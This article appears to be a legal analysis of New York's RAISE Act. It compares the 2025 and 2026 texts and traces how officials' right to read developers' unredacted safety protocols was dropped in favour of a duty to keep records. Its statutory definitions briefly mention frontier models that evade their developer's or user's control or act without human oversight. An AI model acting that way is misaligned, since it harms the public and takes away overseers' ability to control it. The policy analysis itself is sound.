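# Regulator access to unredacted safety protocols under New York's RAISE Act

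## The RAISE Act, its two texts and the officials involved

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that applies to companies training the most powerful artificial intelligence models. They must write and publish a document explaining how they keep those models from causing mass harm, and report serious incidents to the state. The law has had two versions, which differ on whether state officials may read the document in full.

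The 2025 text, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, required developers to show officials their safety documents on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The 2026 text, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaces the earlier one entirely and omits this requirement. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under it, developers must keep any redacted material for five years and send the state certain confidential reports, and a new state office may write rules that require more. As of December 2026, nobody has enforced any of these provisions.

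### The safety document and its black bars

A frontier developer is, roughly, a company that trains models at the limit of what AI can currently do. Its safety document sets out which dangers it tests for, which test results would be alarming, and how it would respond. The 2025 text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), called this document a "safety and security protocol". It required the protocol to describe the developer's protections against severe harm, its cybersecurity and, in detail, its testing procedure, and to name the senior staff responsible for compliance.

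The final version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* of 2026, has a "frontier AI framework" instead. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model), and the risks of models the company uses in-house. The legislature found that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information.

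A detailed account of how a company tests whether its model can assist with a biological weapon may hint at which steps are hard. Details of how the company guards its model's weights could help someone steal them, and competitors would also want to see its testing methods. Both texts therefore let the developer publish a redacted copy of its safety protocol. The 2025 text allowed redactions for public safety, trade secrets, employee or customer privacy, and information that state or federal law keeps confidential or otherwise controls. The 2026 text drops privacy as a separate ground and adds the developer's cybersecurity and the national security of the United States. Under either version, the developer decides what to redact and doesn't need an official's approval first.

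Access to the whole document matters because a reader of the public copy cannot tell whether a redaction covers a real trade secret or a weak test. This matters more under the 2026 text, which lets the state's Attorney General seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. If the relevant threshold is redacted, she cannot tell from the public copy whether the company complied with it. However, every unredacted copy in a government file is another that could leak.

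### From bill to law, twice

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill and introduced it in March 2025. The Senate print, S6953-B, is dated 27 March, but its wording is later, since the B marks a second round of amendments. Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that the governor did not receive it until December and that hard bargaining followed.

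That delay is ordinary in New York. A governor's time to decide starts when the legislature delivers a bill, so late delivery leaves months for talks. Outside the budget, she can only sign or veto a bill, not edit it.

A chapter amendment gets around this. Each bill that becomes law is a numbered chapter of that year's laws, and a chapter amendment is a second bill that changes the chapter. The governor and the legislature agree on the changes, she signs the original bill as it stands, and the legislature passes the second bill when it returns in the new year. Until then, the original version is the law, even though both sides have agreed to change it.

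Hochul did this with the RAISE Act. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, she objected that the bill placed wide-ranging duties on developers of large models "without adequate specificity", and said that she and the legislature had agreed on changes. The law firm Davis Polk says she approved the bill on the condition that those changes pass. Although a chapter amendment can be as small as a new date, this one repealed the whole article and replaced it with one based on a California law, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported.

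The second bill, S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly, was introduced on 6 January 2026, passed the second chamber on 11 March and was signed on 27 March, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The 2025 text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by a plain count was 19 March 2026. The amendment moved the start to 1 January 2027, but Hochul signed it eight days after the original date. On a literal reading, the 2025 text was therefore in force for about a week in March, with its right of access intact. Neither Davis Polk nor Wiley Rein mentions this gap, and it probably has no practical consequence. The new start date applied as soon as she signed, and the repeal also takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the old article will never operate again.

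### Who falls under the Act

Both texts begin with the amount of computing used to train a model and set the same threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, but their tests otherwise differ.

Under the 2025 text, a model counted as a frontier model if it exceeded the computing threshold and its computing cost more than $100 million, counting only the final training run at average US cloud prices. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its computing cost more than $5 million. Distillation means using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The main duties fell on a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. The spending total mattered only for a company whose frontier models were all distilled, since any other frontier model already cost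 more than that.

The 2026 text drops the cost tests and the distillation route. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modifications. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework.

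The change from spending to revenue affects which companies count as large developers. A start-up that spent $150 million training one model past the threshold of 10^26 operations, and has sold almost nothing, would have been a large developer under the 2025 text. Under the 2026 text it is an ordinary frontier developer, which must report serious incidents and publish a short report with each model it releases but does not need a framework. The 2026 text also covers some models that the 2025 text would not have covered, such as one that a high-revenue company trained past the same threshold for $80 million. Cases like the second should become more common if computing keeps getting cheaper.

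Both versions apply only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Both also exempt academic research at accredited universities, though the 2026 version limits this exemption to universities in the state.

The framework must address "catastrophic risk". In the 2026 text, this means a foreseeable, material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and that a frontier model will have contributed materially to the harm. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition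 excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The 2025 text used the term "critical harm" and set a higher casualty threshold of one hundred deaths or serious injuries. It also covered weapons and unsupervised criminal conduct. It did not treat loss of control as a separate category, but included it among the things a developer had to test for.

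### The officials

Attorney General Letitia James, the state's chief lawyer, can sue developers for penalties under either text. A new unit in her office will lead enforcement from 1 January, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The 2025 text gave the right of access to both her and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, which handles the state's preparations for terrorism and disasters. The 2026 text does not name the Division. The Department of Financial Services (DFS) supervises banks and insurers and, since the amendment, houses the office that administers the Act.

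That office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, which registers large developers and receives the reports the Act requires. Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Registration has since opened, and large developers must complete it by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

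### Telling which text a summary describes

Many law-firm notes and press reports on the RAISE Act describe the superseded 2025 text, in whole or in part. Anything published between June and December 2025 can only describe that text, and a reader today may mistake the right of access in it for current law. Both versions have the same title and occupy article 44-B of the General Business Law, so neither the title nor the article number shows which version a piece describes.

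Sources from the winter of 2025–26 are harder to use because the law as signed then differed from the version agreed in negotiations. On the day of the signing, the sponsor's press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), used the 2025 term "safety and security protocols". The same day, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported incident-reporting duties "for both big and small models", which fits the negotiated terms, but the text Hochul had just signed put that duty only on large developers. Government Technology's *New York's New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards* described an oversight office as part of the new law, though only the amendment would create it.

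Lawyers also mixed the two texts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* told clients that the signed act "reflects" the negotiated amendments, but acknowledged in the next sentence that the amendments were not yet part of the enacted text. In January 2026, Orrick described reports of "critical harm", a term from the 2025 text, alongside the new office inside DFS.

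Even notes on the final version sometimes confuse it with the old one. Davis Polk's account of catastrophic risk refers to a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model, which is the 2025 wording for critical harm. Wiley Rein lists the computing threshold among the amendment's additions, but the original text already included it and only the revenue test was new. These errors are small, and both notes are otherwise sound guides to the law that takes effect in January.

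The vocabulary usually settles which text a writer had in mind.

| Feature | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Bill numbers | S6953-B, A6453-B | S8828, A9449 |
| Safety document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| Harm in view | Critical harm (100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage) | Catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) |
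| Who has the main duties | Large developer (over $100 million spent on training compute) | Large frontier developer (over $500 million in annual revenue) |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | DIGIT, inside DFS |
| Maximum penalty the Attorney General can seek | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
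| Unredacted safety document | Officials may see it on request, subject to federal law | Developer keeps the redacted information for five years |
| Section on the Attorney General's penalties | § 1422 | § 1427 |

The 10^26 threshold and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents can't be used to tell the two texts apart, since they appear in both. A summary that mixes terms from both columns was most likely written in the months between the two signatures, and its account of what officials may see needs checking against the 2026 text.

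## The right of access in the bill passed in 2025

In the 2025 text, one 35-word subparagraph gave the officials the right to read a developer's safety protocol. It was in § 1421(1), which listed what a large developer had to do before deploying a frontier model. "Deploying" included some use by the developer itself. What an official would have found on asking depended on the other items in that list.

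### The duties in § 1421(1)

Paragraph (a) of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the signed print, S6953-B, required the developer to implement a written safety and security protocol. Because it said "implement", a developer that wrote a good protocol and then ignored it would have broken the law.

Paragraph (b) required the developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol, with the dates and records of every revision, for as long as a frontier model remained deployed plus five years. A company that released a model in January 2027 and withdrew it in June 2029 would have had to keep the copy until June 2034. The period could be longer for a developer with one protocol for all its models, because paragraph (b) refers to "a" frontier model while the matching rule on test records refers to "the" frontier model. Read literally, paragraph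 (b) required that developer to keep the copy until five years after it retired the last of its models.

Paragraph (c) required the developer to conspicuously publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send that same copy to the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, whether or not they asked for it. It also required the developer to give officials access, on request, to the protocol itself, "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, written for clients, says that the redacted copy went to the two state bodies "if requested", but the bill required a request only for the fuller version.

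Paragraph (d) dealt with records of tests and their results, and paragraph (e) required appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The subdivisions after the list barred a developer from deploying a model that posed such a risk and required it to review the protocol every year and publish it again after any material change. They also barred it from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents that § 1421 required. An official who found a protocol inadequate would therefore have had grounds to act. *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a clause-by-clause reading by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, argued that the Attorney General could have sued over an inadequate protocol before anyone came to harm.

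### Redactions for the public and for officials

The developer could redact the public copy to protect public safety, to the extent that it could reasonably predict the risks. It could also redact the copy to protect trade secrets, privacy, legally confidential information, and other information controlled by state or federal law.

Developers could redact the officials' copy only where federal law required it. That removed the two grounds a developer would most likely invoke for its testing methods, public safety and trade secrets. Federal trade secret law lets an owner sue someone who steals a secret, but it doesn't require the owner to hide it from a state official. State confidentiality law was no longer a ground either, and a privacy redaction would have been allowed only where a federal privacy statute required it.

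The exception still mattered because federal law restricts classified information about nuclear weapons to people with the right clearance, and a protocol had to address the risk that a model would help someone build such a weapon. A developer that had tested for this risk with a federal agency might have had pages it could not lawfully show to state officials. Summaries often leave the exception out. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), for example, described access to "the unredacted protocol" without the exception and named only the Attorney General as having it.

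### Why the clause did not reach test results

The access clause covered only the safety and security protocol. The bill's definition of the protocol required its account of testing to cover whether someone could misuse or modify the model, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model, and whether the model could escape the control of its developer or user. Officials would have learned how the developer planned to test the model, but not necessarily the results.

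Paragraph (d) required a developer to record, "as and when reasonably possible", the specific tests and results used in its assessments, and to keep those records for as long as the model remained deployed plus five years. The records had to be detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. The duty covered only assessments that § 1421 or the protocol required, so a developer could run other tests without recording them.

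Paragraph (d) did not require the developer to show these records to anyone. Its reference to third parties set how much detail the records needed but gave no outsider a right to read them. To get the results, the Attorney General would have had to rely on her general legal powers, which the 2025 text did not change.

Two law firms gave their clients a different account. Kilpatrick Townsend's *From Transparency to Oversight* described test materials that developers must keep in enough detail "to support regulatory review and independent audit". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), developers had to keep "documentation about" the protocol for five years and make unredacted versions available to both state bodies. That wording could include test records, and it omits the years of deployment from the retention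 period. Hunton and Mowshowitz correctly list the test records as something to retain, separately from the document that officials could request.

The access clause would, however, have covered any test results that a developer wrote into its protocol. But the definition of a protocol did not require results, and a company that expected officials to read its protocol had little reason to include them.

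### What the clause left open

The clause that sets out who may request access is poorly drafted. It gave access to "the attorney general and" the Division "or the attorney general", naming the attorney general twice. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the twin bill A6453-B, has the same wording, so the repetition was not a printing error in one chamber's version.

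The access clause probably names the Attorney General twice because of a drafting mistake. The second print of the bill, S6953-A, which the New York State Senate also published, gave access to the Division "or the attorney general". It required the redacted protocol and the incident reports to be sent to the Division alone. In the next print, the drafters added the Attorney General before the Division in all three places but left "or the attorney general" at the end of the access clause.

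The most sensible reading is that either office could ask on its own, as in the earlier print. A developer that wanted to keep the Division out could have argued that the Division had to ask jointly with the Attorney General, whose own right of access held on any reading.

The clause also set no deadline for answering a request, although the legislature did set a time limit elsewhere in the same section, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A developer could therefore have spent weeks checking what federal law required it to redact, and an official would have had trouble showing that the delay amounted to a refusal.

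Officials did not have to give a reason, suspect a violation or wait for an incident before requesting a protocol, and nothing limited how often they could ask. This was the clause's most useful feature for the state because it would have allowed officials to read protocols routinely. For example, an official could have requested every large developer's protocol in the same week and compared them.

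The term "access" was vague. The developer had to "transmit a copy" of the redacted version but only "grant" access to the fuller one, so a cautious company might have offered a supervised reading room and let no copy leave the building. It is unclear whether that would have satisfied the clause. The difference in verbs supports the company's reading, but an official who could take nothing away would have found it hard to get an expert's opinion on a testing procedure.

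The bill also required developers to do everything in the list "before deploying" a model. Taken literally, this would end the right of access on release day. The legislature probably did not intend that, since it made developers keep the unredacted copy until five years after the model was withdrawn.

The 2025 bill had no confidentiality rule. It did not restrict what officials could do with a safety protocol or whom they could show it to, and it did not exempt protocols from requests under the state's public-records law.

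### Penalties for refusing

Refusing a proper request would have violated § 1421, and under § 1422 the Attorney General could sue over any violation of that section. She could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one, with the amount depending on severity. She could also ask for a declaration that the developer had broken the law, or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. (Davis Wright Tremaine gave the maximum penalties as $1 million and $3 million, which were the negotiated figures and not those in the bill that Hochul signed.)

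In a dispute over access, an injunction was probably the stronger remedy. A court weighing the severity of the violation might well have considered a late or over-redacted document minor and set a penalty far below the $10 million maximum. An injunction would have required the developer to hand over the document, and a developer that defied it would have been in contempt of court. The Division could not sue in its own name, so if a developer refused it access, it would have had to persuade the Attorney General to act. The bill gave private citizens no right to sue.

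### An example: the bioweapons threshold

Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps people plan the production of a dangerous virus. Volunteers with no laboratory training attempt the task, half using the model and half using only internet search. The developer's safety protocol commits it to withhold the model if the group using the model outscores the other by more than a set number of points, but that number is redacted in the published copy.

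The company has two plausible reasons for the redaction. An attacker might learn from a published threshold how much dangerous help the company tolerates, and the scoring method might be a trade secret. Both were good grounds for redacting the public copy.

The Attorney General now asks for the protocol under the access clause. The company can't use either ground against her, so it has to show her the page unless it can point to a federal law that requires it to withhold the number, perhaps because it came from classified work with a federal agency. She reads that the threshold is 40 points. She can ask a biologist whether 40 is reasonable and compare it with other developers' thresholds. If it is far too lax, she may have the start of a case that the company's safeguards are not appropriate.

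She then wants to know how the model scored. If the gap was 45 points and the company released the model anyway, it failed to implement its own protocol. She couldn't tell this from the page in front of her, which would look the same if the gap were 5 points. The gap is in the test records, which the Act gives her no right to see.

The company could also have made the threshold harder for the Attorney General to obtain by moving the number into an internal testing manual, citing the manual in the protocol, and handing over only the protocol. The Attorney General would have had a good argument that a manual setting out the testing procedure in detail was part of the protocol, because the 2025 text defined a protocol by its function rather than its title, but a court would have had to decide.

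Even an unredacted protocol might contain no numerical threshold. The 2025 text required developers to describe their testing procedure in detail but, unlike the 2026 text, did not mention thresholds. A company could have described its test at length and written that senior staff would then judge the risk. Mowshowitz thought a developer could even write that it ran no tests, at the risk of a lawsuit. That seems hard to reconcile with the duty to describe the testing procedure in detail, but he was right that the text prescribed very little of the protocol's content.

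### The audits in the first print

The bill's first print, S6953, which the New York State Senate published on 27 March 2025, would have given only the Attorney General access to a developer's fully unredacted safety protocol. The access provision made no exception for federal law, though a separate section stated that the Act would not apply where federal law preempted it. This print would also have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year.

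The bill would have given the auditor access to any unredacted materials the audit required, which would surely have included test records. The auditor's report had to assess in detail the developer's steps to comply and its internal controls, identify any failure to comply, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer would publish a redacted version and send it to the Attorney General, who could ask for the unredacted report. In the example, an auditor who compared the threshold with the result would have had to report the breach, and the Attorney General could have read about it without seeing the raw data.

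The first print required protocols to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The signed version required only that the protocol "enable" the developer or a third party to comply with the Act, which is weaker and rather unclear. The first print also barred developers from stopping or punishing employees who went to the Attorney General with concerns about critical harm, so test results could also have reached her that way.

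The audits and the employee protections were removed between the bill's second print and its third. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* dates the second print 3 June and the third 9 June, three days before both houses voted. The exception for federal law first appeared in the second print. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reported that the audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. On the employee protections, it quoted Assemblymember Bores, whose office believed that New York's Labor Law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

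The bill kept the paragraph on test records, which still required enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, but it no longer gave any outsider a right to read the records. That requirement is probably why so many readers assume that someone in government could ask for them.

Many summaries also describe the audits as law. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed them even though the legislature had already passed a bill without them. Davis Wright Tremaine and Kilpatrick Townsend included them in accounts of the act that Hochul signed. Kilpatrick Townsend's mistake came from using an earlier print. Its note identifies the signed bill as A6453-A, the second print, and mentions employee protections that only the earlier prints contained. The mistake was easy to make. In the comments under Mowshowitz's article, one reader quoted an outdated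 definition from the Senate's website, and another replied that the site's download link led to an old version of the bill.

The B print of the bill is almost certainly the one that became law. Plural Policy's *S 6953* shows no new print between 9 June and the bill's delivery to the governor on 9 December. The 2026 amendment, on the New York State Senate's site, identifies the article it repeals as the one in S6953-B and A6453-B.

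### California's SB 1047

Much of this wording came from California. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) describes the RAISE Act as inspired by SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 over concerns that it could stifle innovation. The enrolled text, the final version that both houses passed, shows that the two bills were close.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have made a developer give the Attorney General "access to the unredacted safety and security protocol upon request". The first print of New York's bill uses the same phrase. The California bill also contains the five-year retention rule, the test records that a third party could replicate, the annual audit and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, mostly in nearly identical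 language. The separation of the protocol from the test records also appears in SB 1047, which would have given the Attorney General the protocol and the audit report on request, but not the records.

California's bill made up for that by requiring the developer to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance every year, and within 30 days of first releasing a model or putting it to use. The developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. The statement had to give the outcome of the developer's assessment of whether the model could cause critical harm, and estimate the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent it. The Attorney General would therefore have learned the conclusion of the tests without asking, though not necessarily the scores. New York never adopted this requirement, and after 9 June its bill had no audit requirement either.

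SB 1047's duties also began earlier, before a developer started training a model, so California could have asked for a protocol while the model was still being built. New York's duties began before deployment. The first two prints of the New York bill required a newcomer to write a protocol before training its first frontier model and to send the state a redacted copy, but the final print dropped this requirement too.

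California's SB 1047 exempted from the state's public-records law any protocol or audit report that a developer disclosed to the Attorney General. The RAISE Act copied the sentence before that exemption almost exactly, but no printed version of the bill included the exemption.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | First print, 27 March 2025 | Second print, 3 June 2025 | Signed text, 9 June 2025 print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
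| Who could request the protocol | Attorney General | Attorney General | Division or Attorney General | Attorney General and, on the likeliest reading, the Division |
| Redactions in the officials' copy | None | None | Only if federal law requires | Only if federal law requires |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exemption from public-records law | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty, first then later violations | 10%, then 30% of the model's computing cost, only for actual harm or imminent danger | 5%, then 15% of the computing cost of all the developer's frontier models | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million |

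New York's bill could have penalized a developer more heavily than California's SB 1047 for refusing to show its protocol, with a fine of up to $10 million for the refusal alone. SB 1047 reserved its percentage fines for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Under that bill, a developer that only refused to show its protocol would usually have faced a court order and no such fine.

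The change from percentages to fixed sums on 3 June lowered the maximum penalties for developers whose total computing cost exceeded $200 million, the point at which 5 percent is $10 million and 15 percent is $30 million. Under the March print, a developer that had spent $2 billion on training its frontier models would have risked up to $100 million for a first violation, ten times the maximum in the bill that passed.

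## How the 2026 amendment replaced access with a duty to keep records

New York removed the RAISE Act's access clause when it rewrote the law around a different California statute, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets them redact it, but gives no official a right to read the redacted parts. In December 2025 Governor Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's wording with SB 53's, and the 2026 text came out of the negotiations that followed.

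### How SB 53 became the base text

The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on 9 December, which gave her until 20 December to sign or veto it. *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Lapowsky's article for the AI news site Transformer, reported that Hochul had responded with a draft that replaced the bill's entire text with that of SB 53, almost word for word. Lapowsky relied on two people who had read the draft, and one source summed up the governor's message as "Take it or leave it". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) gave the same account, also based on people who had read the draft.

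AI companies had been asking for a bill closer to SB 53, according to Axios. One set of rules for both states is cheaper to follow than two, and *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), from the trade group Tech:NYC, later welcomed the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". But Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language, and that Hochul's draft went further than the group had asked.

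Critics of copying SB 53 argued that it already applied to the same companies, so repeating it in New York would mainly let a second attorney general penalize them. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it.

Hochul was under political pressure from both sides. In the week Hochul sent her draft, Leading the Future began running advertisements against Assemblymember Bores, then a candidate for Congress. The political fund's backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations do not affect government decisions. President Trump added to the pressure with an executive order on 11 December. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explained that the order directed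 the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

The talks stalled at first. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul treated her draft as a best offer and the legislators could not accept it. The two sides eventually agreed to keep SB 53 as the base and change parts of it.

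The legislators won a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, instead of California's 15 days, and extended the duty to incidents a developer reasonably believes have happened. They also won a new office in DFS with power to make rules. Davis Wright Tremaine mentions reports that Hochul wanted a flat maximum penalty of $1 million. The two sides settled on $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

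They also changed the central requirement slightly. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" various risks, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck (2026) thought the change of verb might modestly raise expectations. The words "in detail" probably matter more, because the Attorney General can cite them against a framework that is thin or heavily redacted.

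In exchange, the sponsors gave up the spending test for large developers, the coverage of distilled models and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Bores said the outcome proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety".

### No published reason for dropping access

Hochul gave her reasons in Approval Memorandum 76 of 2025, which BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) records as the last action on the bill. She objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". The long extracts quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine and by Berman and Oberfield do not mention officials' access to safety protocols.

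Her objection explains some of the rewrite. The 2025 text required developers to describe "reasonable" protections without listing what the description had to cover, whereas the framework must cover ten set subjects. Her objection doesn't, however, explain why the amendment removed access. The access clause was vague about deadlines and what counted as access, but a sentence or two could have fixed both problems.

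The memorandum is also an unreliable guide to the final deal. In it, Hochul called the agreed changes "certain clarifications", although they included repealing the entire article. She also wrote that a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company had modified could describe the limits of its knowledge, but the 2026 text has no such provision.

The sponsors gave no reason either. Their press release on the New York State Senate's site lists how the deal goes beyond California's law, and mentions access only in connection with incident reports. The legislative findings in the amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), if anything support access, since they describe mandatory disclosures as necessary to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety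 and transparency bill*, attributed the changes as a whole to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

Few people seem to have noticed the loss of access. Lapowsky, Axios and City & State each listed what the bill was losing, but none of them listed access. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the Attorney General could have read the unredacted protocol under the original bill. It then says that the new DFS office would "receive the safety and security reports" instead of her, which makes it sound as if the right had moved to DFS. But the 2026 text doesn't require developers to send the office their frameworks, though the office may consider adding that requirement by rule.

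The most likely explanation for the clause's disappearance is that SB 53 didn't have one. Hochul's draft removed everything in the RAISE Act, so the sponsors had to argue for each provision they wanted back, and access may not have been a priority. Bores's article supporting the original bill, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, listed the bill's main requirements as a published safety plan, compliance with that plan, incident reports and no release of models that a company's own tests found unreasonably dangerous. It did not mention officials reading the unredacted plan. Developers may also have objected to the clause in private, and the sponsors may have traded it for the office's rulemaking power, but there is no public evidence of either.

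### The eight days in March

The amendment was not yet law on 19 March 2026, when the 2025 text was due to take effect. According to AI Law Wiki, the Senate passed the amendment by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January, and the Assembly passed it on 11 March. The legislature delivered it to Hochul on 20 March, and she signed it a week later as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.

Section 3 of the amendment replaces the 2025 act's ninety-day rule with a fixed date, 1 January 2027. Section 5 makes that change effective immediately, while the repeal and the new article take effect on the same date as the 2025 act. The drafters evidently expected the amendment to be law before 19 March. Neither section makes the new date retroactive or mentions the possibility that the 2025 act had already taken effect.

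On a literal reading, the old text was in force for eight days, from 19 to 26 March. During that time the Attorney General could have asked a large developer for its protocol, and a developer that released a frontier model without one would have broken the law. There is no sign that she made such a request or that anyone brought a claim. A violation from those eight days could in principle still be penalized, since repealing a law does not normally cancel liability already incurred under it. But a court would probably hesitate to penalize a company for ignoring an article that the governor and both chambers had already agreed to replace.

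Even if the 2025 act took effect on 19 March, section 5 did not bring the new article into force then. Section 5 gives the new article the same effective date as the 2025 act, but section 3 changed that date to 1 January 2027 as soon as Hochul signed.

Commentators did not discuss the gap. Berman and Oberfield told readers in December that the law would be enforceable 90 days after the signing. In January, Skadden cited "reports" that the law would start on 1 January 2027, although under the only enacted text it would still start in March. After the amendment, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* described enforcement as "now delayed until January 2027", and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) said developers had gained time to prepare. Neither firm mentioned that the original date had passed before Hochul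 signed the amendment.

### Redaction and retention under § 1421(5)

Section 1421(5) of the 2026 text replaces the access clause and closely follows the corresponding rule in SB 53. It permits only redactions "necessary" to protect public safety, US national security, or the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, or to obey state or federal law.

A developer can redact trade secrets on that ground only if they are its own. If an outside company tested the model and wants its methods kept secret, the developer would need another ground for redacting them. A confidentiality agreement would not by itself provide one, because it is not a law. The 2025 text defined a trade secret, roughly, as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The 2026 text does not define the term, so a court would have to look to other law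 for its meaning.

The 2025 text allowed redactions only in the safety protocol. The 2026 text allows them in anything that a frontier developer publishes to comply with § 1421, including the report that accompanies each new model and the justification that a large developer must publish when it materially changes its framework. The permission does not extend to the incident reports and risk summaries that developers send to the state under § 1422.

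A developer that redacts something must describe "the character and justification" of the redaction in the published version. This is better for the public than the 2025 text, which would have let a company redact without explanation. A helpful note might read "numerical limit for the biological weapons test, withheld because it would show attackers how much help the model may give". However, the duty applies only as far as the reasons for the redaction permit, so a company could argue that even naming the test would help an attacker, and write only "public safety". It is unclear whether every redaction needs its own note, though the singular "such redaction" suggests that it does.

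The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The text doesn't specify when the five years begin, but the natural starting point is publication. On that reading, a company that publishes a framework in January 2027 could destroy the redacted passages in January 2032, even if it still offered the model they concern. The 2025 text would have required the company to keep them until five years after it withdrew the model. If the company publishes a new version of the framework with the same passage redacted, the five years presumably start again for that passage.

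The company also has to keep less. Read literally, the amendment requires it to keep only the redacted text, without the rest of the document or the record of revisions that the 2025 text required. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises developers to prepare to keep unredacted versions of whole documents. This is sensible, since a number would be hard to explain to a court three years later without the sentence around it.

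The duty to retain arises only if the developer redacts something. A developer that puts its numerical threshold in an internal manual and leaves it out of the framework has redacted nothing, so § 1421(5) doesn't require it to keep the number. Nor does the text clearly require the framework to include the number. The Attorney General could argue that it does, because the framework must describe in detail how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, but a developer could describe its method at length without giving the figure.

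### What officials lost

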